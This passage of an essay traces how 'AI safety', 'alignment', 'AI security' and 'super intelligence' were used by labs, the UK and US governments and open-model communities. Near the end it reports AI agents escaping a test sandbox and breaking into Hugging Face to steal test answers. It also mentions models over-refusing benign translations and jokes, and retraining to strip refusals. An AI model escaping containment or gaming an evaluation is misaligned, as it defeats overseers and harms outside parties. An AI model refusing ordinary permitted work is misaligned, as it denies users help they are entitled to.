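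The comparison with nuclear safety also made the company's task sound better understood than it was. Engineers know what a meltdown is and roughly what causes one, whereas the report on Slashdot described the question of how to stop an AI system from running amok as still largely philosophical. AIwire reported that Sutskever hoped to engineer safety into the system itself instead of adding guardrails afterwards, much as Yitz had wanted companies to stop relying on filters in front of an unchanged model. But Sutskever gave few details about how. In The Star's *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024), he predicted that everything people knew about AI would change again, and that only then would the most important work on the safety of superintelligence happen.

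Safe Superintelligence had one practical advantage over OpenAI in keeping the two meanings of "safe" apart. Sutskever said that its first release would be the superintelligence itself, so it had no chatbot to moderate and no customers who might be annoyed by refusals. Investors were willing to fund this plan, and Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025) records that the company raised $1 billion in September 2024. Sutskever became chief executive the following summer, after his co-founder Daniel Gross left, and told staff and investors that the company had the computing power it needed.

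## "AI security" and "super intelligence": the names governments chose

In June 2024, Sutskever explained that his small company didn't mean "safe" in the sense of "trust and safety". Eight months later, the British government made a similar distinction when Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Krueger had worked at the institute. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (2025), Britain had founded it in November 2023 as the world's first publicly backed AI safety institute.

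### Bias and speech in the British announcement

Critch, Yudkowsky and OpenAI had all explained their new names without mentioning freedom of speech. The British government did mention it. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it promised that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would study the most serious risks, such as people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, commit fraud or sexually abuse children.

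In the same press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". This is hard to reconcile with a promise to leave something out, unless the institute had never done much of it. Kyle took that position ten days later in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the team's work didn't centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as discrimination. Other parts of his department, including a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, handled those subjects. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that its focus had been on security from the start.

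Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut any attention to bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He thought the government was abandoning risks it had earlier committed to tackling through the AI Safety Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that he also wanted someone to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

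Kyle and Birtwistle could both be right if the old institute had promised to cover more than its staff worked on. That would fit the history of the word "safety", which let the government promise something to everyone. It would also mean that by renaming the institute, the government mostly withdrew a promise and stopped little research.

The government also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office to study crimes that use AI, starting with ways to stop abusers from making sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the country's cyber security centre. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. It took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning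 towards military uses of advanced AI, and warned that the systems' own vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

Trust and safety teams on online platforms also deal with child sexual abuse images. The British government therefore separated crime from opinion, grouping some illegal content with biological weapons, whereas Sutskever had separated catastrophe from content. This could satisfy someone who had objected to chatbots lecturing users about politics, but not someone who wanted a model that never refuses anything. When a tester finds that a chatbot will help with a chemical weapon, the obvious remedy is to train it to refuse.

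### The American charge of censorship

On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said such standards would no longer limit innovators, but CAISI would ensure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

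Carvao (2025), a technology policy writer at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick described national security as a pretext in his first sentence and as the aim in his last. Kyle had just used the same idea to keep the British institute out of arguments about speech. Lutnick didn't say who had censored what, and his quoted remarks don't include the word "safety", which he was removing from the institute's name.

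His complaint fits a wider charge, that AI safety has served as a cover for censorship or for "woke" AI. In July 2025, Trump signed an order to keep the federal government from using AI models that include "ideological biases or social agendas", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it. Conservatives had reason to suspect that a "safe" model came with somebody else's politics. The best evidence for the charge comes from the companies' own products. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2, it listed its ban on political images under "safety". Krueger rejects the charge but concedes that early safety work on bias made it easier to bring, and he mentions later studies that found language models biased against conservatives.

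But this evidence is about companies and doesn't show that the government's institute censored anyone. The tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI don't suggest that it did, either. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their systems' capabilities, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. FedScoop, a government technology news site, judged that the body's main role "appears to be more or less the same". If censorship had been a large part of the old institute's work, that role should have changed more.

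Krueger answers that the people making the charge "weaponized" confusion about the word "safety" to dismiss unrelated worries, including human extinction. They are unrelated because a chatbot's politics have no bearing on whether anyone could control a machine much smarter than people. Krueger isn't sure how well the tactic worked, and CAISI's duties don't settle the question. The American government kept testing AI for some very serious dangers after it dropped the word "safety". But the department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and nobody can demonstrate in advance that a future system would wipe out humanity. It also told CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries, while people who fear extinction worry about covert behaviour in every advanced system, including those American companies build.

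In July, Carvao argued that the change of name marked a shift in priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition with other countries. CAISI's duties partly support his argument. It tests whether AI is dangerous, but it is also supposed to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by foreign governments, which is an unusual job for a testing body.

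### An adversary in place of an accident

Politicians chose both names. Kyle told Parliament "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute", and Lutnick acted under Trump's direction. The people who had discussed renaming AI safety on LessWrong and the EA Forum could only recommend a word, whereas a minister can rename an institute in a single speech. Its researchers then have to describe their jobs in the minister's terms.

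People who study catastrophic risk showed little enthusiasm for the British name and little opposition to it. Krueger mentions the rebranding only in passing, as a side effect of the political attack on "safety". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the British press release that his company would keep working closely with the institute. He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just signed an agreement with the government about using AI in public services. The loudest objections came from groups like the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work on subjects the new name left out.

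The argument for "security" is that the word implies an adversary. Kyle said the institute would protect citizens from people who want to turn AI against the country's institutions and its democratic way of life. That description fits terrorists, hostile states and criminals well, but it fits a machine that turns against its makers only if the machine counts as the adversary, which is roughly what a LessWrong commenter meant when suggesting "security" in 2022.

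In Parliament, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks won't come only from people who misuse AI "but from the models themselves". He said the country couldn't ignore those risks and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. He also promised to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". So the extinction problem was still included after the change of name, but readers of the press release wouldn't have known, because its examples all involve people doing harm with AI.

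Even when read broadly, "security" fits other dangers badly because they involve no enemy. A self-driving car can crash without being attacked, and the economy of self-running companies in ARCHES becomes deadly without any machine disobeying. "Safety" covers both, but calling them "security" problems would mean treating them as attacks or leaving them to somebody else.

Fraud fits the word "security", but it is far from a catastrophe. Because "AI security" covers both fraud and engineered plagues, it is almost as broad as "AI safety", the name it replaced. The British government's new name no longer suggests rules about speech, but someone who works on extinction risk at the AI Security Institute still has to explain which kind of security they mean.

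### An executive order about a word

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law allows. People worried about extinction had long used "superintelligence" for the danger itself, AI far more capable than people. Hindustan Times published the order's full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but they don't have to revise old ones. Where the order applies, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

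Trump said he wanted the change because "artificial" sounded bad. He told the United Nations in September that the word "makes intelligence fake", according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, and his social media posts had also suggested "supreme" and "superior". He told reporters that artificial intelligence was "like fake news", as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The order gives a different reason, that today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they named the field seventy years ago. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

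Hindustan Times described the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image while Americans were blaming it for high electricity prices and lost jobs. It cited a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Yitz had hoped that better words would help the public tell different dangers apart, but the White House wanted a better word because the public was already worried.

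The order defines "super intelligence" as anything US law already defines as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments to meet objectives set by people, so a program that recommends films would qualify. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities the order praises, and to say whether it should change or replace the old one. A narrower definition could bring the official meaning closer to the usual one, but the proposal would need Congress or further presidential action to take effect.

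The Week quoted two academics who criticized the term "super intelligence". Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said that it "exaggerates the current capacities of AI" and doubted that it would stick. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said that developers had every incentive to call their products super, but that this was "just marketing".

The exaggeration creates a practical problem for people who work on extinction risk. The prefix "super" had protected "superalignment" from dilution, but it no longer distinguishes anything, since in American official documents every AI company now has a superintelligence. If someone says that nobody should build a superintelligence until it is safe, an official who follows the order literally could think they oppose software that people have used for years. Using different spellings for the two meanings, "superintelligence"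 and "super intelligence", won't help much, since listeners can't hear the difference.

### Leadership, hacking and human control

The order's definition of "super intelligence" covers only the technology, not the concern about extinction or a race. American officials have mostly used the term when talking about staying ahead of China, and sometimes when talking about dangers. Those dangers are real and some are grave, but they seldom include human extinction.

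The race is clearest in the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge and gave the group the task of ensuring "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that a country in the lead could deal better with the other risks. That argument has some merit if the main danger is a hostile government with better AI. It doesn't address the danger of a machine that nobody can control, which would threaten the winner as much as anyone else.

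Some of the Force's work concerns safety. It has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, and it will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and breaches, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. But the report is for Trump, who, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

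The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on the same day as the order, comes closer to the old concern. Six technology leaders signed it with him, including Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories promised four layers of control:

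- each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team checks that the monitoring works;
- an independent auditor or evaluator checks it from outside;
- an independent committee of the company's board oversees the rest.

In the first layer, the companies also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They had a recent reason to promise this, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' systems. People who fear extinction expect AI to do the same kind of thing on a larger scale, attacking targets its makers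 never chose. None of the four layers mentions extinction, but "alignment" does appear in them, and so in a document signed by a president. Christiano would recognise the sense of the word, since the companies promised to make their technology behave "as intended".

The promise is also weak. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. The companies haven't agreed on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to make these steps law later.

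After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in late September, the White House announced that the two men had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, described the dialogue as covering both the risks and the benefits of the technology.

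Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. He also said they would go on competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). People worried about extinction have wanted testing before release and humans in command for years. Bessent presented these measures as ways to manage a rivalry, which may be the only terms on which the two governments would discuss them.

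Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They did agree on one limit. Bessent said afterwards that humans should always take part in military decisions "that SI makes", and that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had asked for the two countries to make sure that "AI remains under human control". The agency was still using "AI" two months after the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the new term.

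## How open-model communities received the new names

By the summer of 2023, some developers of open-weight models were using "alignment" to mean ChatGPT's refusals and political leanings. So the new names reached people who often disliked the old one, including the open-source developers Yitz had worried about losing a year earlier. A better name could help only with any hostility that came from confusing extinction research with content rules. Some people may have understood the difference but distrusted the companies that used the names, or opposed any limit on publishing a model's weights.

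### "Alignment" as inherited refusals

Eric Hartford's 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* explains how "alignment" came to refer to a model's refusals. Hartford, a developer, had retrained several open models to refuse much less. Most open chat models of the time had learned to converse by training on collections of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline certain questions, so the collections contained refusals, and the open models learned from them when to refuse and how to word it. Hartford wrote that a model trained this way "learns alignment."

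He gave an example from one of these collections, in which a user asks for help with a puzzle about a spy who has to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The answer is a refusal to assist with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". The puzzle could hardly have hurt anyone, but training on that answer made models slightly more likely to refuse requests.

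Hartford thought ChatGPT generally followed American law and popular culture, with a liberal and progressive bias, though he admitted that outsiders couldn't know all of OpenAI's reasons. He thought its rules were good for a public website, where a chatbot shouldn't explain how to make bombs or methamphetamine, and he saw that they protected the company from lawsuits and bad publicity. But he objected to the same rules on a machine he owned. His toaster and knife do what he wants, so he saw no reason for an AI on his own computer to argue with him. He also argued that novelists need villains who do terrible things, and that curiosity about how a bomb works isn't a crime. He thought Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each be able to have a model that suits them. He called this "composable alignment", which means starting with a model that follows instructions but has no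 such rules, and letting each group add its own.

By Christiano's definition, Hartford was asking for more alignment, because he wanted a model that tries to do what its user wants. He called such a model "unaligned" because he took "aligned" to mean aligned with OpenAI's wishes. His essay doesn't mention extinction. His comparison with knives and lighters, whose owners are responsible for any harm, depends on the tool doing what its owner intends. It also works better for small harms than for enormous ones such as an engineered plague, after which punishing the owner would do little good.

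Most of the comments visible under the essay are friendly. One sceptic asked how Hartford could remove "biased" answers without adding a bias of his own. Another accused him of presenting a wish for erotic role-play as a fight for justice. In a follow-up, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford said he had asked GPT-4 for counter-arguments because his human opponents tended towards "shrill demagoguery". GPT-4's reply used "alignment" to mean the ethical guidelines and constraints built into a model, much as Hartford did. He found some validity on both sides but judged his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct".

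Nous Research, a company that retrains open models and publishes the results, kept "alignment" as a word of praise but used it to mean alignment with the individual user. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes a "neutrally-aligned" model, made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1, mostly on answers written by other AI models. In *Freedom at the Frontier*, Nous Research complains that many models refuse simple questions or "hallucinate an authority’s form of morality", and promises AI that will align with individuals and what they want. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted Teknium, a co-founder, as saying that the goal from the start was a model "that aligns with you, the user", rather than with a corporation.

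Nous Research used the terms "user-aligned", "neutrally aligned" and "unencumbered by censorship" in one short announcement of its next model, Hermes 4. VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* summed up the company's view of safety guardrails as "annoying as hell". "User-aligned" and "neutrally aligned" don't mean quite the same thing, because a neutral model would favour nobody, whereas a user-aligned one takes its user's side, even against somebody the user plans to defraud. Nous Research was hardly misusing the word "aligned", since the original definitions had never specified whose intentions counted. The company gave an answer that many of its customers liked.

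### "Superalignment" and the fear of a closed future

In the small discussions that followed OpenAI's announcement of "superalignment", people argued about things other than refusals, though someone who had learned the word "alignment" from Hartford could easily have taken the new term to mean even more of them.

On 6 July 2023, the day after the announcement, Blaed (2023) copied most of it into Free Open-Source Artificial Intelligence, a community Blaed had started on Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run discussion sites. The community lists about 3,000 readers. The post got 8 points there and 38 in a general technology community on the same network. Blaed was interested that OpenAI was ready to admit how close such breakthroughs might be, and hoped everyone could benefit from them.

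One reader of the post, who had been cynical the year before, took some hope from the growing attention to alignment. Another asked whether OpenAI was sincere, or was mixing "fear-mongering and virtue signaling" to secure the best position in a heavily regulated, closed-source future. Blaed had wondered the same and gave it as a reason for starting the community, saying that a few companies shouldn't control everyone's future. Blaed still hoped that OpenAI would turn out to be "the good guy" but wanted it to have more competitors. The reader who questioned OpenAI's motives didn't mention what ChatGPT would or wouldn't write.

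A commenter called Entropius didn't think ChatGPT was anywhere near sentient, but argued that if an AI ever had a mind like ours, forcing it to work would be slavery. Entropius compared this to a robot from another planet using living brains in jars to do its computing, which would horrify us. The only ethical way to make such an AI, the commenter argued, would be to plan for its legal personhood and eventual freedom, and "this Superalignment stuff" showed that OpenAI had no intention of doing that. Blaed liked the comparison but replied that people are very quick to project human qualities onto technology.

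Entropius understood OpenAI's definition well. The objection makes sense only if superalignment means controlling a very capable mind. A clearer name would have made the objection stronger.

On Hugging Face, the main site for publishing and downloading open-weight models, the user shoopenenok asked in *Superalignment* who on Meta's Llama team was working on superalignment. The user, who admitted to having little experience with alignment, called it "the main requirement" for the whole development process and warned that "super AGI" would arrive very soon. Shoopenenok admired Meta's policy of releasing its models and evidently saw no conflict between that and wanting controls against future dangers.

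Programmers on Hacker News, a large technology forum, later discussed the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues in a thread that drew 149 points and 201 comments. A commenter called wavemode doubted that language models would ever become AGI, because they learn from the output of human intelligence and not its inputs. Wavemode compared this to trying to forecast the weather from a record of rainy days, without measuring air currents and fronts. If that is right, there will be no superhuman language models to align. The comparison is weaker for models that also learn by trial and error, since they can test whether a solution works as well as learn what people wrote about it. Wavemode's objection was a prediction about technology and did not depend on what the research was called.

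Because these commenters chose to speak up, their forum comments can show that a view existed but not how common it was. Still, none of their objections depends on mistaking superalignment for a content policy.

### "Safe" superintelligence and its founders

The announcement of Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 brought out more distrust, this time of the founders. On 20 June, Tsai (2024) collected early reactions in *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a post on a blog read by software developers, most of whom had no particular connection with open models. Tsai didn't understand how the company could know whether its work was safe, and thought people were more worried about what humans would do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. The technology writer Om Malik asked what "safe" even meant for superintelligence, and the journalist Simon Sharwood asked who the investors were.

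The post drew six comments. The first said the founders had waited far too long to leave OpenAI and had surely made money from what they were now warning about. This reader considered most language-model technology a "parlor trick" and wondered whether the founders secretly agreed and were making money from it again before the hype faded. Another reader said the climate crisis was a more important technical problem than superintelligence and that AI was making it worse by wasting energy. A third called alignment a speculative branch of philosophy tied to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology.

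A commenter called Old Unix Geek defended the word "safe". The commenter wrote that a safe superintelligence would understand the consequences of its actions well enough not to kill us, but wouldn't have to be safe "in the sense of safe spaces", and might well tell you that you were obese. This is close to Sutskever's distinction between nuclear safety and "trust and safety". But the commenter's first example of safety was that the machine wouldn't tell users how to engineer viruses to kill people they hated, so even a reader who separated the two kinds of safety more clearly than most counted a refusal as part of safety.

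Old Unix Geek, a commenter, had also seen the term "AI" lose its meaning. When the commenter was studying for a PhD in the field, it meant what people now call AGI. Then people began calling everything AI, and the researchers who still wanted to build a general intelligence needed a new term.

### When people did confuse the subjects

There is some evidence of real confusion elsewhere. One programmer, writing after the first wave of open models in 2023, blamed "Timnit Gebru and Eliezer Yudkowski" together for slowing AI down by years. The programmer believed engineers had spent tens of thousands of hours on "alignment" to stop AI from ever saying anything taboo, and said an ordinary home computer could now run a model that was "absolutely unfiltered". Gebru and Yudkowsky would not have considered themselves allies, given his scorn for "academic-left handwringing".

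A different name might have spared Yudkowsky some of the blame. But the same programmer was also angry that OpenAI had stopped publishing its models, charged for access and wouldn't truthfully answer questions it considered dangerous. Those complaints were about OpenAI's decisions, so they would have remained even if everyone had used the right words.

Another forum commenter called alignment a "non-sense concept" and wrote that "hard-coded alignment is simply censorship". The commenter argued that people keep one another in line through consensus, need dissenters to show them when the consensus is wrong, and can change their minds when given a good reason or new evidence. This argument has some force against permanently fixing one group's opinions in a machine, and ARCHES raised a related problem when it asked whose values a machine should follow. The argument is much less attractive when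 applied to a rule that the machine mustn't wipe out humanity, because few people would want a superintelligence to be open to persuasion on that point. The commenter treated all of alignment as a set of opinions and so never had to consider that case. A name for the extinction problem alone might have improved the argument.

### Andreessen and the word he found clear

Marc Andreessen, an investor and prominent supporter of open-source AI, seems to have understood the differences between the names when he wrote his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that people who feared being killed by AI had used the term "AI safety", that people worried about harmful output had since taken over the movement under the name "AI alignment", and that the first group now wanted to call its subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". He acknowledged that the new word was clear, though not many people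 had adopted it.

Andreessen's history of the word "alignment" differs from Krueger's, in which people who feared extinction used it first. But he separated the worry about what AI might say from the fear of extinction, as Yudkowsky would have wished, and rejected both. He thought content rules for AI would repeat the fights over trust and safety on social media, with a small group of people deciding what everyone else's machines could say. He dismissed the fear of extinction, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

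People who fear extinction answer that a machine could cause it by being very good at pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend, even if it isn't alive and doesn't hate anyone. Andreessen's toaster, like Hartford's, is a poor example because a toaster can't make plans. Yudkowsky wanted people to have this disagreement, and by that measure his word worked. But it didn't persuade Andreessen, who still wanted open-source AI to spread freely.

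At least one person at OpenAI also used "notkilleveryoneism" in a friendly way. When the company announced the Superalignment team a month later, Nat McAleese, one of the researchers joining it, confirmed on Twitter that this was the notkilleveryoneism team, according to a forum summary of the launch. The word described the team's purpose too bluntly for an official announcement, but an employee could use it as a joke that colleagues and critics would both understand.

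### SB 1047 and the right to release weights

A different name for AI safety could not have settled the conflict over SB 1047, an AI bill that California's legislature debated in 2024. The bill covered the most expensive AI models. It would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, and to be able to shut their models down. A company can shut down a model on its own machines, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Supporters of open weights feared that developers would stop publishing models if they could be held responsible for what others did with modified copies.

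Legislators amended the bill several times, partly to meet this objection. They limited the duty to shut a model down to copies still under the developer's control. They also removed the "limited duty exemption", according to Mowshowitz's June 2024 newsletter *AI #69*. The exemption would have freed developers from most of the bill's requirements if they could show in advance that a model had no dangerous abilities. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

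The bill's full title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, included forms of both "safety" and "security", but neither word reassured its opponents. The bill was plainly meant to prevent mass casualties, and people could oppose it without mistaking it for a rule against offensive chatbot output.

Both sides accept that nobody can undo a release. People who fear extinction conclude that any check has to come beforehand, while for people like Blaed the permanence is much of the attraction, since no company or government can later take the model away. The two sides can understand each other and still want different laws. They would have less to argue about if developers could reliably show that a model was harmless before releasing it, or if safeguards survived retraining, but Hartford's models showed how easily a skilled person could remove refusals.

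OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is some evidence against the theory that AI companies talk about danger in order to suppress open competitors. It doesn't refute the theory, because a company can oppose one bill and still favour rules that suit it better. The suspicion persisted, and a year later a programmer wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had once imagined themselves as the "stewards" of AI, and that "safety" was just "an angle for regulatory capture", meaning a way for established companies to get rules that shield them from competition. The comment ended "God bless China". Chinese companies were by then publishing many of the strongest open models.

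### OpenAI's own open models

That comment appeared in a discussion of gpt-oss, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that "safety is foundational to our approach to open models". The release gave OpenAI a chance to improve its reputation among people who considered it closed and censorious, and at first this seemed to work. AI News, a digest that checked 12 Reddit communities and 29 Discord servers that day, welcomed the models with the title *They put the Open back in OpenAI!* (2025).

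In one long discussion on release day, programmers mostly compared speeds, prices and memory requirements. One recalled "the safety outrage of releasing Llama" and was delighted that a laptop could now run a model from a leading company. Another mentioned self-improving AI, the "proverbial skynet" for pessimists and the "singularity" for optimists, only to explain that it went beyond most definitions of AGI.

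The open-model communities' serious argument about dilution was over the term "open source". One commenter insisted that OpenAI's models were only "open weight", because the company had kept back its training data. Others compared publishing only the weights to giving away a finished program without its source code. One urged people to keep fighting over the terminology, because calling a "blob of neural network weights" open source was "diluting the term". An opponent replied that the licence made the models open source by definition and that nobody would ever get the training data. People who defend the meaning of "open source" this carefully should have some sympathy with Krueger's complaint about "alignment", even if they don't share his fears.

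The friendly mood ended when people ran into the refusals. In a separate discussion, one user had asked a gpt-oss model to translate a chapter of a science fiction novel, and it refused because of an innocent two-sentence romantic remark about two minor characters who were 17. The user noticed that the model's written reasoning was mostly checking the request against a policy. Another user, who often discussed sex in daily life, found that the model refused to help with ordinary emails and translations.

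busssard (2025), in *OpenAI OSS Model Policy Contains Directions on Rokos Basilisk*, reported an odder case. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment, first posted on LessWrong, about a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. When busssard asked for a limerick about it, the model's reasoning included a long worry about whether the subject was "disallowed content", because it was "a concept about AI". The post got one point and no replies. It is a tiny piece of evidence, but it describes a content policy getting in the way of a joke about dangerous superintelligence, so a user could meet both meanings of "AI safety" in a single reply.

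One commenter questioned the complaints about gpt-oss, saying that people who said the model had "no soul" rarely explained what they were trying to do with it. Failing to follow instructions could mean that a model breaks a data format a business depends on, or only that it "won't pretend to be a horny elf". The commenter didn't mind erotic role-play but wanted people to be honest about wanting a model for it, since the two faults matter to different users.

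Another commenter attributed companies' heavy filtering of sexual material to religious conservatives, feminists and big companies that wanted inoffensive customer-service bots. The commenter also blamed "AI safety folk" who thought a tight leash on today's models was an ethical duty, "lest future iterations take over the world", and AI companies that liked the story of a takeover. Someone else answered that most people didn't think the issue was very important. In reply, a commenter agreed that a maths tutor for ten-year-olds should never produce pornography, but asked whether removing a model's ability to produce it wasn't anti-porn "in the most literal sense".

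The commenter with the list knew that some people feared an AI takeover, and blamed that fear for the filters. A new name would not change this belief, as it might for someone who thought "AI safety" just meant filters. The belief has some basis, since one of Yitz's readers had defended such filtering as practice for larger dangers, though Mowshowitz himself disliked refusals. An annoyed user couldn't tell from a clearer name which of the people worried about extinction had wanted the refusals.

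Mowshowitz was fairly restrained in his own round-up, *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. He thought the models were clearly good at the kinds of reasoning OpenAI had aimed for, but reported that many people had complained of obtrusive safety mechanisms and weak general knowledge. He added that many users had apparently set the models up wrongly, so the early reports might be unfair.

Users who complained about censorship didn't always favour models from outside America. In *This model’s censorship is insane*, a discussion on Hugging Face, users argued over whether a Chinese model's silence about the Communist Party was worse than gpt-oss's caution about politics and jokes. One user told the complainers to go back to their "censored, toothless, boring OpenAI models". Another disliked bias of any kind. These users applied the word "censorship" to any company's or government's rules they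 found in a model, and their complaints had little to do with American talk of extinction.

OpenAI's next open release, gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025), was closer to what Hartford had wanted. The model checks content against whatever safety policy a developer supplies. *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), an article on Hugging Face, called this good news because safety tools were leaving the "black-box vaults of big labs", and argued that users and developers should create safeguards together, without paternalism. So at least some people in the open-model community were happy to use the word "safety" when they could write the rules themselves. They were still using it for content rules, though, and writing those rules doesn't address the danger of an AI that ignores any rules it is given.

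### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the site where these communities keep their work, and reached internal datasets and service credentials, according to ThreatCluster's *Hugging Face Faces Security Breach from Rogue AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI had not intended the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own and called the incident "unprecedented", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026).

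The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explained the attack the next day. OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its guardrails switched off. The model broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and then into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. On both accounts, they had pursued a goal by means nobody had authorised and harmed a company outside the test. The attack had nothing to do with offensive text, and it was a small version of what people who work on extinction risk fear.

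Willison called the story "wild" and stressed that, in his view, it made the strongest case yet that unequal access to powerful models was hurting people's ability to secure their software. *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, a blog post by the forensic software maker ElcomSoft, describes the basis for this view. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face reconstruct the attack, so its staff used open models instead. OpenAI's account mentioned the open models but not the refusals.

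Hartford's complaint about refusals applied here too, with more at stake. The victim of an attack needed help at once, and other companies' content rules hindered it. But the attacking model's guardrails were switched off, and the same kind of rule might have kept it inside the test by making it reliably refuse to break into other people's systems. Cointelegraph's *Hugging Face Hack Exposes The Open-Weight AI Cybersecurity Paradox* (2026) similarly argued that the Chinese open-weight models Hugging Face had relied on were useful for defence, but potentially dangerous in other hands, because they lacked guardrails.

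After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that "AI safety won’t be solved by any single company working in secret", according to ElcomSoft. ThreatCluster reported that he met OpenAI's executives and asked for "radical transparency", including the records of what the agents had done, and for $100 million worth of computing power to improve cybersecurity. His use of "AI safety" clearly covered agents that escape their makers' control. His remedy was more openness, which he would presumably have recommended before the attack too.

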